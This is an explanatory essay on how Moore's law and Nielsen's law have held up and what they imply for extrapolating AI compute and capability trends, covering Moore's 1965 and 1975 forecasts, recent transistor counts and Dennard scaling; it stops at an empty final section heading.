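# Moore's law and Nielsen's law as precedents for extrapolating AI progress

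## The two laws and how AI forecasters use such trends

Moore's law, in its best-known form, is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Nielsen's law is the observation that a high-end home user's internet connection gets 50% faster each year. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published his forecast in 1965. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, published his in 1998. Both men saw growth at a roughly constant percentage rate in past data and extrapolated the trend.

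Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now extrapolate trends in the computing power behind AI models and in the length of the tasks those models can finish. They often cite Moore's law as evidence that this method works, but rarely mention Nielsen's law.

### Chips, connections and training runs

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Computers represent data as ones and zeros, and a switch can stand for one of these digits by being on or off. Circuits of many switches can add, compare and store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a thin piece of silicon on which a manufacturer builds many transistors and their wiring together, instead of joining separate parts. A chip's component count includes its transistors and other elements, such as resistors and diodes. Moore's law concerns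 this count, not how fast a computer runs, although people often use it as a claim about speed.

Bandwidth is the rate at which a connection can carry data, measured in bits per second. A bit is a single one or zero. Nielsen's record starts in 1984 with a modem that carried 300 bits per second, according to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019). A one-megabyte photograph, which is eight million bits, would take more than seven hours to transfer at that speed and less than a tenth of a second at 100 million bits per second.

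The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. Its developer trains it by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly so that the output improves. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. A developer can raise that total by buying more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones, but only the last of these has much to do with Moore's law.

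### Why steady growth makes a straight line

Suppose a quantity starts at N₀ and grows by the same fraction g every year. After t years it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

On ordinary graph paper this is a curve that stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log N(t) = log N₀ + t × log(1 + g)

which is the equation of a straight line, because the logarithm rises by the same amount, log(1 + g), every year. A logarithmic scale builds this conversion into the axis. Equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at even intervals, and anything that grows by a constant percentage climbs in a straight line.

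Exponential trends appeal to forecasters largely because they form straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which makes them easy to extend. The same scale also makes errors look small. On an axis that spans six powers of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 5% of the graph's height.

The doubling time is the time that a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. It is the T that solves (1 + g)^T = 2, so

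doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 50% a year this is 0.693 / 0.405, or 1.71 years, which is 20.5 months. Four rates that recur in discussions of the two laws work out as follows.

| Rate | Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's forecast of 1965 | 100% | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| A popular version of Moore's law | 59% | 18 months | about 100-fold |
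| Nielsen's law | 50% | 20.5 months | about 58-fold |
| Moore's revision of 1975 | 41% | 24 months | 32-fold |

Some people remember Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months and others as a doubling every two years. Their forecasts differ by a factor of three after ten years and a factor of ten after twenty, even though they may think they agree. Estimates of bandwidth growth also differ. Knittle (2016) wrote in *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law*, a paper for the cable industry's research laboratory, that the telecommunications industry uses Nielsen's law to forecast connection speeds, and that the speeds of the fastest services on sale may have grown by closer to 60% a year than 50%. He didn't debate the difference, which was reasonable for his purpose, but over a decade 50% annual growth gives a 58-fold increase and 60% gives a 110-fold increase.

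IEEE Spectrum's *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth* contains a mistake of this kind. It reports the claim that telecommunications data rates double every 18 months, and supports it with home connections that ran at 1,200 bits per second in 1980 and were about a thousand times faster in 2001. But a thousandfold increase in 21 years is about ten doublings, or one every 25 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a 16,000-fold increase, to nearly 20 million bits per second.

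A much larger error concerned internet traffic. Odlyzko complained in *Internet growth* that almost everyone, including a former chairman of the US communications regulator, repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every three months, when it was really only roughly doubling each year. Over five years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic about a million-fold, compared with 32-fold if it doubled each year.

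### From an observed regularity to a forecast

Moore's law and Nielsen's law are observed trends, not laws of nature. Koomey (2010) described Moore's law as an empirical observation about the economics of chip production, not about physical limits, and CircleID calls Nielsen's law an interesting observation. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points. Each law became a forecast only when its author assumed that the causes of past growth would keep producing it. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore expected the rate to hold over the short term but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

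One way AI forecasters use the precedent is as evidence that extrapolating trends can work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews methods for predicting when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. These include tracking and extending trends in training compute, test scores and similar measures. The report lists as one strength of such extrapolation that it has "historically performed reasonably well in adjacent domains", and Moore's law is the only example it gives.

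The remark that extrapolation did "reasonably well" is fair, but it is a weak argument because it depends on which forecast is judged. In 1975, Moore revised his doubling time from one year to two. A forecaster who kept the original rate for another decade would have expected 1,024-fold growth by 1985, while the revised rate gives 32-fold. Moore's law is also famous because it lasted, so anyone who looks for precedents among famous trends will find mostly those that lasted and miss others, such as the supposed doubling of internet traffic every three months.

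The same review estimates that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. That range is fairly narrow as a description of the past, but extended for ten years it runs from about one million-fold to about 60 million-fold. The high end is 1.5^10, or about 58, times the low end, which is the same growth that Nielsen's law predicts for a decade.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, use Moore's law as an ingredient. They multiply three yearly growth factors:

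- 1.5 for computing power per dollar, which they group under Moore's law and related improvements
- 2.5 for spending on computing hardware
- 3 for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same AI performance with less compute

Multiplying the annual growth factors gives 11.25 for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues also apply this concept to the world's whole stock of AI computing. They round the growth factor down to 10, which compounds to ten billion over ten years. Without the rounding, the total would be about 32 billion. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress runs at 6 times a year, which would increase the unrounded total by a further factor of 1,024.

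They acknowledge that the uncertainties compound, and they think Moore's law is perhaps the least uncertain of the three factors. Hardware improvement is also the smallest factor, accounting for about a sixth of the combined slope on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from spending and algorithmic progress, for which the report relies on about a decade of data, compared with six decades for hardware. The long record of Moore's law therefore supports only a small part of the forecast.

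Other writers compare the speed of AI progress with Moore's law. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find that many AI measures have doubling times shorter than Moore's two years. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, for instance, has doubled about every seven months. They correctly convert this into growth of more than 200% a year and more than 1,000-fold in six years, compared with eightfold under Moore's law. They then describe the resulting AI systems as "over 1000 times as capable", but the underlying data measure how long a task takes a skilled person, and a task that takes a thousand times as long does not obviously need a thousand times the ability. They caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

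In *The Decade of AI Super-Acceleration*, Nielsen (2024) adopted an estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years, and expected AI to reach the level of top human experts by 2027. He expected gains from specialised AI chips to slow eventually to the pace of Moore's law. He did not mention his own law, though it would have been a natural comparison, since it is another long-running exponential trend in computing and depended on companies replacing equipment across whole networks.

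Uncertainty about a doubling time can affect a forecast even over a single year. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from a model with a time horizon of five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast was raised to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, but even that soon looked too low.

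### What to ask of the precedent

Moore's law and Nielsen's law can support a forecast about AI only if it is clear what is being measured, what drives the growth and what could stop it.

Measurement is a problem even for Moore's law. In *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, Moore (1995) remarked that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot. AI forecasters also use the name for different quantities. O'Neill and colleagues use it for a doubling of transistors per chip every two years, which is 32-fold growth in a decade. Genewein and colleagues use it for computing power per dollar, which they take to grow 1.5 times a year, or 58-fold in a decade. Progress in AI itself is harder to measure than the number of components on a chip. Sarma and colleagues point out that the relationship between test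 scores and general intelligence is unclear, and that developers may tune a model to a test once the test becomes a target.

Fitting a line to a trend also does not identify its cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many AI tests into one capability score, finds that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, and extends the trend to a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper warns that this method leaves out the drivers of the trend, which might weaken, or might strengthen if AI systems speed up AI research. Moore's explanation for the trend in chips, in *Understanding Moore's Law*, was that his law "is really about economics". The Computer History Museum adds that the prediction became self-fulfilling as engineers worked to keep up with it. Something similar may be happening in AI, where Sarma and colleagues observe that companies' forecasts and investments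 reinforce each other.

Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that a trend must end. Sarma and colleagues report that four large technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. If that sum grew 2.5 times a year, the rate in the DeepMind calculation, it would pass $180 trillion in the seventh year, which is more than Nielsen's figure of $140 trillion for the output of the world economy. Spending growth must therefore slow well before the ten years are up. Genewein and colleagues allow for this, and estimate that even with no growth in spending, better hardware and methods would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, or about a million-fold in a decade. Limits on chips, electricity or research progress are harder to date, because nobody can calculate them from the trend line alone.

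## What Moore predicted in 1965 and 1975

In 1965 and again in 1975, Moore forecast how many components a chip would hold. He made the first forecast by extending the past trend. For the second, he worked out which improvements had produced the trend and how long each could last. This allowed him to foresee a slowdown, although he got its date wrong.

### The cheapest number of components

In 1965 integrated circuits were hard to sell because they cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and few customers outside the US military and space programme could afford them. The magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the business, and he argued in the article that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics. As he later told Gibbs (1997) in *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview for Scientific American, he had no real feeling for how precise the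 forecast was, and his argument did not depend on its precision.

The argument rests on two opposing effects. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make whether it had five components or ten, partly because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. Doubling the number of components on a simple chip therefore nearly halved the cost per component. But a larger circuit had more places where a manufacturing defect could do damage, and one defect could ruin the whole chip. The yield, which is the share of finished chips that work, fell as the number of components rose, and the price of the good chips had to cover the bad ones. The cost per component was therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components, beyond which the lost yield outweighed the saving.

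Moore drew this as a U-shaped curve and gave no formula, but a simple model reproduces the shape. Suppose a chip costs K to make however many components it has, and that a chip with n components works with probability e^(−an), where a is the average number of fatal defects per component. Then

cost per working component = K × e^(an) / n

which is lowest when n = 1/a. With one fatal defect for every 50 components on average, a is 0.02 and the cheapest chip has 50 components. Each working component on it costs 0.054K, compared with 0.122K on a chip of ten components and 0.273K on a chip of 200. If engineers halve the defect rate, the cheapest count doubles to 100 and the lowest cost per component halves. Cleaner manufacturing therefore leads to bigger circuits and cheaper components at the same time.

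In 1962, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components, as Moore recalled in 1995. By 1965 that number had risen to about 50. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

Sceptics thought that low yields would make this impossible. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled their reasoning: only 10% to 20% of individual transistors worked, so a circuit of eight would work with a probability of at best 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 390,000. The mistake was to treat the eight failures as independent. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that defects take up space, so a single flaw can destroy two neighbouring transistors, and putting them side by side adds little risk. By 1965 ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of single transistors.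 Moore saw no physical barrier to raising yields further and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed."

Moore's original forecast was for the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, not the largest number that could fit on a chip at any price. He thought the two numbers would stay close, because costs rose so steeply beyond the cheapest point that nobody would go far past it. He was less sure that customers would want such large circuits, and wrote that it might prove more economical to build big systems from smaller, separately packaged chips.

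### From one transistor to 65,000 components

All the data came from Moore's own company, Fairchild. The first point was its planar transistor of 1959, which was a single component, not an integrated circuit. The next few were circuits from its Micrologic family, and the last was a laboratory device of about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released. Moore plotted the component counts on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where they fell close to a straight line that represented a doubling every year.

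A line that starts at one component in 1959 and doubles every year explains Moore's figure of 65,000 components for 1975, since it reaches 2^6, or 64, in 1965 and 2^16, or 65,536, in 1975. His figure of 1,000 for 1970 came from his cost curves. Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, objected that these figures do not add up, because 50 components in 1965, doubled yearly, make 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975.

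In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critique of the law's reputation, Tuomi notes that Moore combined two arguments here, one from cost curves and one from a line through existing chips. They give slightly different rates. On the cost curves, the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component rises from ten to 50 in three years. That is a doubling every 15 or 16 months, and another ten years at that pace would give about 11,000 components, a sixth of Moore's forecast. His cost figures were rough, so the difference may mean little. Still, the yearly doubling rests more on a handful of Fairchild products than on the economic argument.

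Moore checked that his forecast of 65,000 components was physically possible. Manufacturers could already fit a transistor into a square two thousandths of an inch on a side, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 components needed only about a quarter of a square inch. The silicon wafers used for chips were an inch or more across. He also considered heat, and argued that a flat circuit has a cooling surface close to every point that produces heat. The forecast therefore required better yields and tighter packing but no new science, which made it considerably safer than extrapolating from five data points alone.

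Moore's 2006 account describes a 1964 panel at which other people in the industry made forecasts. Patrick Haggerty, an executive from Texas Instruments, predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. (A logic gate is a small circuit that combines ones and zeros.) Harry Knowles of Westinghouse said that a single wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and Lester Hogan of Motorola said that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, the three forecasts imply that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year and spend $30,000 making them. Moore thought at the time that Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right, Hogan was close after adjusting for inflation and larger wafers, and Haggerty's forecast of demand was far too low. The two forecasts that held up were about manufacturing, as was Moore's own article, which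 barely covered demand.

By 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's updated graph was an Intel memory with about 32,000 components. The number of components had grown about 500-fold, to half of what he had predicted. At a public event transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore said that he had forecast ten doublings and got nine. The doubling time over the decade was a little over 13 months.

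Tuomi counts the forecast as wrong because no chip with 65,000 components existed, which is a harsh standard for a forecast of a thousandfold rise. He adds that the memory on Moore's graph was an unusual product that Intel soon withdrew, and that Intel's 8080 processor of the same period had only 4,500 transistors. But the figure of 32,000 does not depend on the unusual product. In the same year Intel introduced a more conventional 16-kilobit memory chip that, by Tuomi's own description, had about 16,000 transistors and 16,000 capacitors, and Moore had always counted both as components.

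Tuomi's point about cost is stronger, because nobody has shown that these chips had the cheapest components in 1975. A new chip is expensive at first and reaches its lowest cost years later. Tuomi suggests that 16-kilobit memories perhaps belong in 1983, judging by the number shipped. With that date, the nine doublings took 18 years, or two years each. The comparison is a little unfair, because Moore's starting point in 1965 was also an unreleased device and would need a later date too. But it shows how much the doubling time depends on which point in a chip's life is plotted.

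### Where the doublings came from

In the conference paper *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the growth since 1959 to three factors. The factors multiply, but if each is expressed as a number of doublings (its logarithm to base two), the doublings add up.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | about 20-fold | 4.3 | 27% |
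| Finer lines | about 32-fold | 5.0 | 31% |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.6 | 42% |
| All three together | about 64,000-fold | 16 | 100% |

Sixteen doublings in 16 years is the yearly doubling of the original forecast.

Chips could grow because manufacturers had reduced the number of defects per unit area of silicon, so a larger chip still had an acceptable chance of working. Components shrank as line widths fell from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. A pattern five times finer in both directions fits 25 times as much into the same area; Moore's figure was 32 because he took it from a straight line fitted to the whole period. He used "cleverness" to mean better use of the space on the chip. Early circuits gave up much of their surface to wiring and to isolating barriers between components, and designers had gradually freed that space for more components.

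Moore measured the contributions of chip area and finer lines, but not that of cleverness. He divided the 65,000-fold increase implied by yearly doubling by the 640-fold increase that area and finer lines explained, and credited cleverness with the remaining factor of about 100. Tuomi objects that the real chip on the graph had about 32,000 components, which leaves a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. Tuomi is right, so one of the 6.6 doublings Moore credited to cleverness had not happened. The correction makes little difference to Moore's forecast because the forecast depended on the other two factors.

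Moore then asked how much more each factor could contribute. He saw no obstacle to larger chips for several years, since reducing defects further was a matter of effort and money. He saw no basic difficulty with finer lines until they reached a micrometre or less, which would allow at least another 25-fold gain in density. He doubted that cleverness in design, which had already supplied more than six doublings, could supply more than another two, a factor of four. The newest memory chips already placed their active parts side by side with almost no empty space between them.

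Without cleverness, 9.3 of the 16 doublings remain. Over 16 years, that is one every 1.7 years, or growth of 50% a year, which happens to be the rate in Nielsen's law. Moore rounded cleverness up to half of the total, which halved the rate and gave a doubling every two years. In 1995 he conceded that the first two factors had really contributed "more like 60 percent", and said he had not thought the data good enough to insist on it. The unrounded figure of 1.7 years, or 20.6 months, is closer to his 2005 estimate that components had been doubling about every 21 months since his revision.

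Moore's analysis is impressive because the total still showed no slowdown in 1975. The points lay close to the old line, and a forecaster who looked only at the line would have continued it. Moore predicted the slowdown because he could see that one of the three causes of growth was nearly used up. AI forecasters who multiply several growth factors together have already separated the causes, as Moore did. The next step is to ask how much further each factor can go.

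A forecaster who breaks a trend into parts can still extrapolate the parts too far. In the same paper, Moore wrote that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later calculated that this implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, the industry's large wafers were about 12 inches (300 millimetres) across.

### The memory chips that failed

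Moore expected the old rate to continue for about five more years, as his graph showed, because of a type of memory that Intel was developing. He wrote that the rate might slow to a doubling of components every two years "by the end of the decade".

A charge-coupled device, or CCD, stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge and passes the packets along a row of closely spaced electrodes. Because the cells inside the array need no separate electrical contacts, designers could pack them very tightly. Intel was already selling a 16-kilobit CCD memory, the 32,000-component chip on Moore's graph. It had a 64-kilobit version nearly ready and a 256-kilobit version in development. Each held four times as much as the one before, enough to keep the component count doubling every year for a while.

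The tight packing of CCDs convinced Moore that gains from cleverness were running out and that growth must slow, but the versions in Intel's laboratories convinced him it would not slow yet.

Then memory chips began to lose bits at random. The errors did not repeat, so engineers could not trace them to a faulty part. Timothy May, who worked on chip reliability at Intel, found the cause in February 1977, according to *Timothy C. May*, a biographical page on the engineering history site ETHW. *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories* (May and Woods, 1979) identified a few parts per million of uranium and thorium, which are radioactive, in the packages around the chips. When one of their atoms decays, it can emit an alpha particle, and a particle that passes through the silicon frees enough electric charge to change a stored bit. Conventional memory chips had these errors too,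 but CCDs were especially sensitive to the particles. Intel used its CCDs to study the problem and released no more CCD memories.

Without the new CCDs, the rate slowed almost immediately. "I knew too much," Moore explained in 2006. His forecast would have been much closer if he had applied the slower rate from 1975. Five years of doubling every year multiplies the component count by 32, while five years of doubling every two years multiplies it by 5.7, so placing the slowdown five years too late was enough to make his forecast for 1980 nearly six times too high. The forecast stayed too high by the same factor after 1980, because the predicted and actual counts then grew at the same rate. The industry reached each level about five years later than the forecast implied.

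Moore's inside knowledge of a few products led him to override a better estimate drawn from 16 years of data. The delay wasn't careless, since he knew what his engineers were building and nobody in 1975 knew about the radioactive packaging.

It is less certain that he was right about the reason for the slowdown. Tuomi points out that in 1979 Moore emphasized a different cause, the difficulty of thinking up and designing products that could use so many components. But when Moore checked the two remaining factors in 1995, the gains from finer lines had stayed almost exactly on their old trend and chip area had fallen only slightly behind. If those two continued as before and overall growth slowed, a third factor must have shrunk, as he had predicted.

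### One law or several

There is a good case that "Moore's law" names several laws, each of which replaced the last as the industry changed. The name came from Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, about a decade after the 1965 article. By then the meaning had shifted. The 1965 forecast was about the number of components on a chip at which each component cost least, while the 1975 graph showed the most complex chips on the market. Tuomi reports that in 1979 Moore labelled the curve a limit, and that most of the Intel chips Moore plotted from 1977 and 1978 fell between ten and a thousand times below it.

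The choice of chips also made the record look smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, he explained in 1979, it was hard to find any product from those years that came close to the possible maximum. The gap concealed a real lag, since it left out even the best chips of the period, not just the ordinary ones that a graph of the most advanced chips can reasonably omit. Manufacturers could have built larger circuits but had no use for them. A package had room for only so many connections, and large circuits tended to be so specialised that a computer might need just one of each. Moore recalled in 2005 that the industry was building only about 10,000 computers a year, too few to repay the cost of designing such chips. Calculators and memory chips ended the problem because both sold in large numbers.

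Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought the graph to a wider public. In 1977 he published articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* that used Moore's data without adding newer chips. Moore's caption had limited the graph to "complex integrated circuits", but the caption in *Science* dropped the word "complex", so a reader could easily take the line to describe chips in general. Many later writers copied Noyce's graphs. It is hard to prove that his articles created the popular belief in an unbroken trend, but they were among the first that non-specialists read.

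From the late 1970s, people increasingly measured the law by memory chips, which consist of one small cell repeated thousands of times. This makes them easy to design and lets them use nearly all the density a factory can achieve. Processors are harder to design and have fewer transistors in the same area. After processors became the industry's best-known product, people began to judge the law by them too, and often by their speed.

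The 18-month version of Moore's law came from Intel's marketing. Dave House, a former Intel manager, explained at the 2005 event that a doubling of transistors every two years was not much help in selling processors. Their performance doubled about every 18 months, so Intel promoted that figure, and people then repeated it as a claim about transistors. (The two figures are consistent if performance is proportional to the number of transistors times their speed, and speed doubles every six years.) Moore agreed on stage that House deserved the credit. The 2004 article in Microprocessor Report had offered a different explanation, a guess that people averaged one year and two, but House's account is more believable because he worked at Intel. Tuomi found that even Intel's website wrongly stated in 2002 that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months.

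Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" goes too far, because it treats every change of meaning as the same kind of fault. Relabelling a trend once the data are in can make any law look accurate, but Moore revised his forecast before the slowdown came. In 1975, when his first forecast had just proved nearly right, he announced that its rate would not last, stated a new rate and gave his reason. He gave little warning, since the change followed almost at once, and he had seen Intel's designs before the public did. Even so, his new forecast could have failed, and it was wrong in one respect.

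Moore also helped to run the business he was forecasting, which few forecasters can do. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, argues that he designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling his companies' chips. Moore said in 2005 that he had only wanted to change customers' minds and had not set the industry a challenge.

Someone who cites Moore's law as a success for extrapolation can therefore count two forecasts in which Moore gave dates and numbers. The 18-month rule and the versions about speed do not count, because people applied Moore's name to them when those trends were already under way.

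## How transistor counts held up and where physics intervened

In 1975, Moore revised his forecast to a doubling of components every two years, which has been roughly accurate for half a century. The benefit of each doubling has changed much more. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so computers sped up as transistor counts rose. Then leakage current stopped engineers from lowering the voltage any further, and clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising.

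### The record since 1975

Memory chips, long the usual measure of Moore's law, are a convenient test of the forecast. An exponential curve fitted to 43 chips from five generations, which went on sale between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, rises at a continuous rate of about 0.31 a year. This is equivalent to 36% annual growth, or doubling roughly every 26 months. Time alone explains 76% of the variation among the chips.

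This curve measures density, in transistors per square millimetre, while Moore forecast the number of transistors on a whole chip. Memory makers typically quadrupled chip capacity every two to three years, which is a doubling every 12 to 18 months. Even at the slower rate, capacity rises fourfold in three years while density rises only 2.5-fold, so chip area must also have grown by about 60%.

The usual starting point for processors is Intel's 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. NVIDIA's Rubin, a current flagship AI processor, went into full production in 2026 and has 336 billion transistors, according to the company's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026). That is about 146 million times as many, or 27.1 doublings. Over 55 years, the count doubled every 2.03 years on average, which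 is close to Moore's figure.

The match depends on what counts as a chip. Manufacturers cut a finished wafer into pieces called dies, and the machine that projects the circuit pattern can expose only a limited area at a time. Each Rubin die is about 800 square millimetres, which is the limit, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. NVIDIA gets past this limit by joining two dies in one package with a fast link. The package also contains memory, which adds another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*.

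| What counts as the chip | Transistors | Average doubling time since the 4004 |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin die | about 168 billion | 25.3 months |
| Both Rubin dies | 336 billion | 24.3 months |
| The Rubin package with its memory | about 2.8 trillion | 21.9 months |
| A whole wafer used as one processor (Cerebras, 2020) | 2.6 trillion | 19.6 months |

NVIDIA has also advertised a "six trillion transistor" board with two Rubin packages and a conventional processor. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* points out that even at a generous 200 billion transistors per die, six trillion would take 30 dies, and the board has only four Rubin dies. Memory explains most of the gap, since the two packages with their memory have about 5.7 trillion transistors.

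Over 55 years these choices change the average doubling time by only a few months, but over a short period they determine the result. NVIDIA's Hopper processor of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on a single die. In the four years to Rubin, the count per package rose 4.2-fold, doubling every 23 months, while the count per die rose 2.1-fold, doubling every 45 months. The same two products can therefore be used to argue that Moore's law is on schedule or that it has slowed to half speed. The count per die is closer to what Moore meant, since in 1965 he treated joining separately packaged circuits as an alternative to building larger ones.

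Moore's 1975 method of splitting the growth into its sources is useful here too. From the 4004 to one Rubin die, area grew about 67-fold, which accounts for 6 of the 26 doublings. Density accounts for the other 20, an average of one every 33 months. Dies can't get any larger unless equipment makers raise the exposure limit, so a single die can now gain transistors only as fast as density improves. Adding dies to the package postpones the problem, but HWCooling reports that NVIDIA dropped a planned four-die version because of technical problems.

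### Dennard scaling

In nearly all modern chips, a terminal called the gate switches each transistor and sits on a thin insulating layer above the silicon. A high enough voltage on the gate attracts charge to the surface below and opens a channel for current. The voltage at which this happens is the threshold voltage.

Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM turned this into a design rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. The rule, now called Dennard scaling, divides every dimension and voltage by the same factor k, and multiplies the concentration of the impurity atoms that control the silicon's behaviour by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

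The benefits follow in a few steps. Current falls by k. Capacitance, which is the charge a part stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by k²/k = k. The delay of a circuit is the time the current needs to move that charge:

delay = capacitance × voltage / current

which scales as (1/k) × (1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k. Power is voltage times current and therefore falls by k². Since the transistor's area also falls by k², the power per unit of area does not change.

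| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, voltage and current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | 1 |

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical factor by which transistor dimensions shrink in one manufacturing generation. Each generation could therefore fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

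Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5. They plotted current against voltage for transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they scaled the axes by five, the curves nearly coincided, though they thought the match was so close partly by luck. They also found that scaling down makes transistors faster but does not speed up signals in wires, because a thinner wire has more resistance. A signal therefore takes as long to cross a scaled-down wire as it took to cross the original.

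The industry never followed Dennard scaling exactly. As Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. This was possible because a change of circuit type had cut power roughly tenfold. After that, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre. Meanwhile, designers doubled clock frequency in each generation by dividing the work into shorter steps, whereas scaling alone would have raised it by 40%. Dennard scaling would have kept power per unit area constant, but in pursuit of speed the industry let it rise about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and 2005.

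### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still lets through a little current. This leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage:

leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold / S)

where S is the voltage needed to change the current tenfold. Heat sets a floor on S, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get past the barrier. At room temperature the floor is about 60 millivolts for this kind of transistor, however small it is. Suppose a real transistor has an S of 100 millivolts. Lowering its threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts then makes it leak 100 times as much, and a chip has millions or billions of them.

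Designers could keep the threshold voltage where it was and lower only the supply voltage, but a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that once the threshold is fixed, changing the supply voltage trades speed against energy. They report that supply voltage fell slowly if at all from the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. By then leakage was also partly a choice. In a chip that does a given job with the least total power, leakage power is about 30% of switching power. A higher threshold would reduce leakage, but the chip would then need a higher supply voltage to maintain its speed.

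Dennard and colleagues devoted a passage of their original paper to leakage, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* says that the paper ignored it. They wrote that this part of a transistor's behaviour "does not scale as desired". They considered dividing the absolute temperature by k as well, but this would have upset the other ratios, and for k = 5 it would have meant running chips at about −210°C.

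In the National Research Council's formula, power per unit area is the number of transistors per unit area times capacitance, clock frequency and voltage squared. Under full Dennard scaling, these change by factors of k², 1/k, k and 1/k², where k is about 1.4 per generation, so power density stays constant. If voltage stays fixed instead, power density rises by a factor of k², which doubles the heat per unit area every generation. If designers also stop raising the clock frequency, power density still rises by a factor of k, or about 40%.

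Processor makers largely stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept growing. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop processor ran at 6.2 gigahertz, about 60% faster. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007, though the exact year matters little. A 2004 Pentium 4 had 112 million transistors, while each of the two dies in Apple's 2025 M3 Ultra has about 92 billion, some 800 times as many.

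The title of the Shape of Code essay is therefore too strong. Dennard scaling was necessary for density and speed to rise together, but transistor counts continued to double for two decades without it. Engineers instead controlled heat by filling much of the added area with memory, which switches less often than the circuits that calculate, and by turning off idle parts of the chip. They also improved cooling, for example by using liquid to cool NVIDIA's Rubin.

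### What replaced the lost speed

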